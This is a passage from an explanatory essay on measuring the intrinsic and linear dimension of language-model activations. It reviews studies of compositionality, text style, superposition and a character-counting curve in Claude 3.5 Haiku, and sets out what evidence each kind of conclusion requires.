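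The dimension's peak across layers may be more informative than its final value. The paper applied each model's final output step to the vectors in earlier layers to find where the right answer could first be read. On the MMLU questions, the sharpest gain in accuracy always came after the peak. The paper reports this as a correlation and doesn't claim that the change in dimension produces the answer.

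### Meaning and surface form

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, varied the text instead of the model. They wrote a template for 17-word sentences, with slots filled from 12 categories of 50 words each, such as nationalities, jobs and animals. In the freest version, the generator chose from each category independently, giving 12 degrees of freedom. The other versions tied neighbouring categories together in groups of two, three or four, leaving 6, 4 or 3 degrees of freedom. Every version used the individual words equally often.

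They also made a copy of each dataset with the words in every sentence shuffled. They measured the dimension of the last token's residual stream for 10,000 sentences at a time in Pythia, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using TwoNN and the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance.

| Change | TwoNN estimate | Directions for 99% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| More degrees of freedom in the text | rises | rises |
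| Shuffled words | falls | rises |
| Wider model | stays about the same | rises in proportion to width |

The last row compares seven Pythia models with residual streams of 128 to 5,120 coordinates. The TwoNN estimates showed no significant trend with width, while the linear count had a correlation with width above 0.99. The models also differ in depth and quality, and a 99% threshold counts very weak directions, so the linear result doesn't show that wide models have more strong directions.

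In early snapshots of Pythia, the TwoNN estimate was higher for text with more degrees of freedom, whether or not the words were in order. After about 1,000 training steps, less than 1% of the total, this difference had largely vanished for shuffled text but settled at about 25 for ordinary sentences. The models began to improve on language tests at around the same time. Linear dimension showed no such change. Lee and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension comes to reflect meaning, while linear dimension reflects the surface form of the text throughout training.

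To study surface form, they compressed the datasets with gzip, a file-compression program, because more varied text compresses less. In seven of the nine models, the linear count had a rank correlation of at least 0.86 with the compressed size of the dataset. For TwoNN the correlations were between −0.36 and 0.05.

The near-zero correlations between compressed size and the TwoNN estimate can mislead, because two opposing effects cancel when all eight datasets are combined. More degrees of freedom raise both measures within the ordinary datasets and within the shuffled ones, but shuffling raises the compressed size and lowers the estimate. The TwoNN estimate therefore does respond to surface variety, and the comparison with shuffled text is better evidence than these correlations that it also responds to meaning.

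That comparison also has a weakness. Every ordinary sentence ends in the name of a job, whereas a shuffled one can end in any of its words, including "the". Osman and colleagues showed that the variety of final words alone can change the estimated dimension. This effect wouldn't easily explain why the collapse appears only during training, but shuffling every word except the last would control for it.

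The estimates also don't equal the number of degrees of freedom. The least and most constrained datasets differ by 9 degrees of freedom, but their estimated dimensions differ by about 25. A choice among 50 words can involve more than one coordinate, because a model can represent each word by several properties.

### What makes one text higher-dimensional than another?

In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) measured the dimension of a different set of points, the vectors of all the tokens in a single text. Their main estimator joins the points into the shortest possible tree and measures how its total length grows with the number of points. In d dimensions, doubling the number of points multiplies the length by about 2^(1 − 1/d), which is 1.83 for 8 dimensions and 1.87 for 10.

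Scientific and technical texts averaged 7.5 to 8 dimensions, news and encyclopedia articles 8 to 9, and essays, forum posts and stories 9 to 10.5. Estimates were higher for texts with a varied vocabulary and lower for texts whose sentences repeated the same words, which may be why scientific writing, with its repeated technical terms, scored low. Grammatical complexity made little difference. A lower estimate doesn't mean a text is easier to read, since medical abstracts are usually harder than short stories.

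Changes that destroyed a text's meaning but kept its pattern of repetition barely affected the estimate. The apparent conflict with Lee and colleagues arises because the two studies measured different things. This study measured the spread of tokens within one text, which depends heavily on which words recur. Lee and colleagues measured the spread of final tokens across many texts, which depends on how the model combines each text's words.

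Pedashenko and colleagues tested whether style changes the dimension using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. Some features were more active in high-dimensional texts, and amplifying them while the model wrote made its text more personal or story-like. Others were more active in low-dimensional texts, and amplifying those made the text more like a formal report.

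The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrote 40 human texts in the corresponding styles. The personal and narrative styles raised the average dimension to between 8.9 and 9.6. Some of the formal styles raised it and others lowered it. The paper's abstract calls both effects causal, but this test supports only the first. The test also measures only how style affects dimension, not whether dimension affects anything the model does.

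### Many features in few dimensions

Superposition makes it impossible to infer how many features a layer represents from the dimension of its activations. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 10,000 features, each with its own direction, and each input activates 20 of them at varying strengths. The directions overlap slightly, but the features remain distinguishable because so few are active at once.

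The activation vectors that combine a given set of 20 features fill a flat 20-dimensional piece of the space. All the activation vectors together form a vast number of these pieces, so their intrinsic dimension is 20 and their linear dimension is 1,000. The number of features could double without changing either dimension.

TwoNN probably wouldn't give an estimate of 20. If the features occur independently, two inputs share only 0.04 active features on average, so in a sample of 10,000 vectors, a vector's nearest neighbours would almost always lie on other pieces. The estimate would therefore depend on how the pieces are arranged.

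### One feature in several dimensions

A model can also use several directions to represent a single quantity. The clearest example is Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To break lines correctly in fixed-width text, the model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the line width, and determine whether the next word fits. The average activations for the 150 possible counts lie on the twisting curve described earlier.

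A weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates explains 98.5% of the variance in the count. A researcher who ran only this test would have missed the curve and might have concluded that the model stores the count along one straight direction.

The bends help the model compare the current count with the line width. An attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between tokens) rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is strongest just before the line is full, which signals that the end is near. If each quantity were represented by one straight direction, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking where the two match.

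Sparse autoencoders can only approximate curves like this, because each of their features is a straight direction. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a related tool that covers several layers, with 10 million features. It split the character count across ten of them. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, the next from about 45 to 65, and so on, usually with two active at a time. Adding up the active features reproduces the curve with slight kinks.

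| What one counts | Result for the character count |
|---|---|
| Coordinates needed to locate a point on the curve | 1 |
| Directions that hold 95% of the variance | 6 |
| Features in the learned list | 10 |
| Values the averages cover | 150 |

An analyst who works from the list sees ten features and all their interactions instead of one variable. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". Describing the curve itself avoids it, but that takes a lot of work and requires knowing which variable to look for. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve through features with overlapping ranges, not by estimating dimension. An estimate for the full residual stream would have mixed the character count with everything else the model was representing.

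### Which conclusions need which evidence

The table orders common conclusions roughly by how much evidence they need.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The activations vary in far fewer ways than the layer has neurons | One estimate, for stated inputs and a stated scale |
| The set is curved or clustered, not flat | A neighbour-based and a variance-based measure of the same vectors |
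| Training produced the pattern | The same measurement on an untrained copy |
| One model or text has a higher dimension than another | Matched inputs, sample size and scale |
| The estimate equals the number of underlying variables | Data whose variables are known |
| The network relies on a direction or curve | Changing it in the activations |
| A lower dimension makes a network more accurate | Changing the dimension with other influences on accuracy held fixed |

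A single estimate can support the first conclusion even if it is off by a factor of two, since 18 and 36 are both small compared with a layer's 4,096 neurons. A single estimate can also expose gross failures. Pedashenko and colleagues found extremely low estimates for text stuck in a loop and extremely high ones for disconnected fragments.

Lee and colleagues' results show why it matters to compare a trained model with an untrained copy. Text with more degrees of freedom had a higher dimension both at the start of training and in the finished model, so this ordering came at least partly from the architecture. Someone who measured only the finished model could think it was learned. Only the collapse in dimension for shuffled text required training.

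Differences between inputs can be just as misleading. In Pedashenko and colleagues' data, a text's dimension correlated with how badly the model predicted it, but only weakly once they controlled for the text's length.

An estimate of dimension can be too low when the data are stretched along one coordinate, as with the digits whose brightness was shifted, so the only direct way to check its value is to use data whose underlying variables are known. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) used synthetic data with a known hierarchy. The estimates for its deep networks fell steadily from layer to layer, as one would expect if the networks were discarding irrelevant variation. The transformers trained on the telephone game allowed a similar check.

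Measuring activations alone cannot establish that a network uses the structure found in them, and the experiments on low-variance directions show that variance can be a very poor predictor of importance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran two tests of their curve. In one, they removed its directions from an early layer and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Removing the curve's directions raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break.

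Gurnee and colleagues then moved the activations along the curve. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, they replaced the part of the activations that represented 42 with the average for other counts. Changing the activations along only the six directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is stronger evidence than removing the directions, because it shows that the position on the curve represents the count. Directions in a network can also represent other features in superposition, so removing them may do unrelated damage. Gurnee and colleagues considered this less likely here because the character count is active on so many tokens.

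The evidence for the last conclusion in the table is still indirect. Weight decay and dropout change the weights, the early layers and the last-layer dimension all at once, so we can't tell from the regularisation experiments which change improved accuracy. Brown and colleagues suggest directly training networks to have a low last-layer dimension, which would come closer to testing the conclusion.
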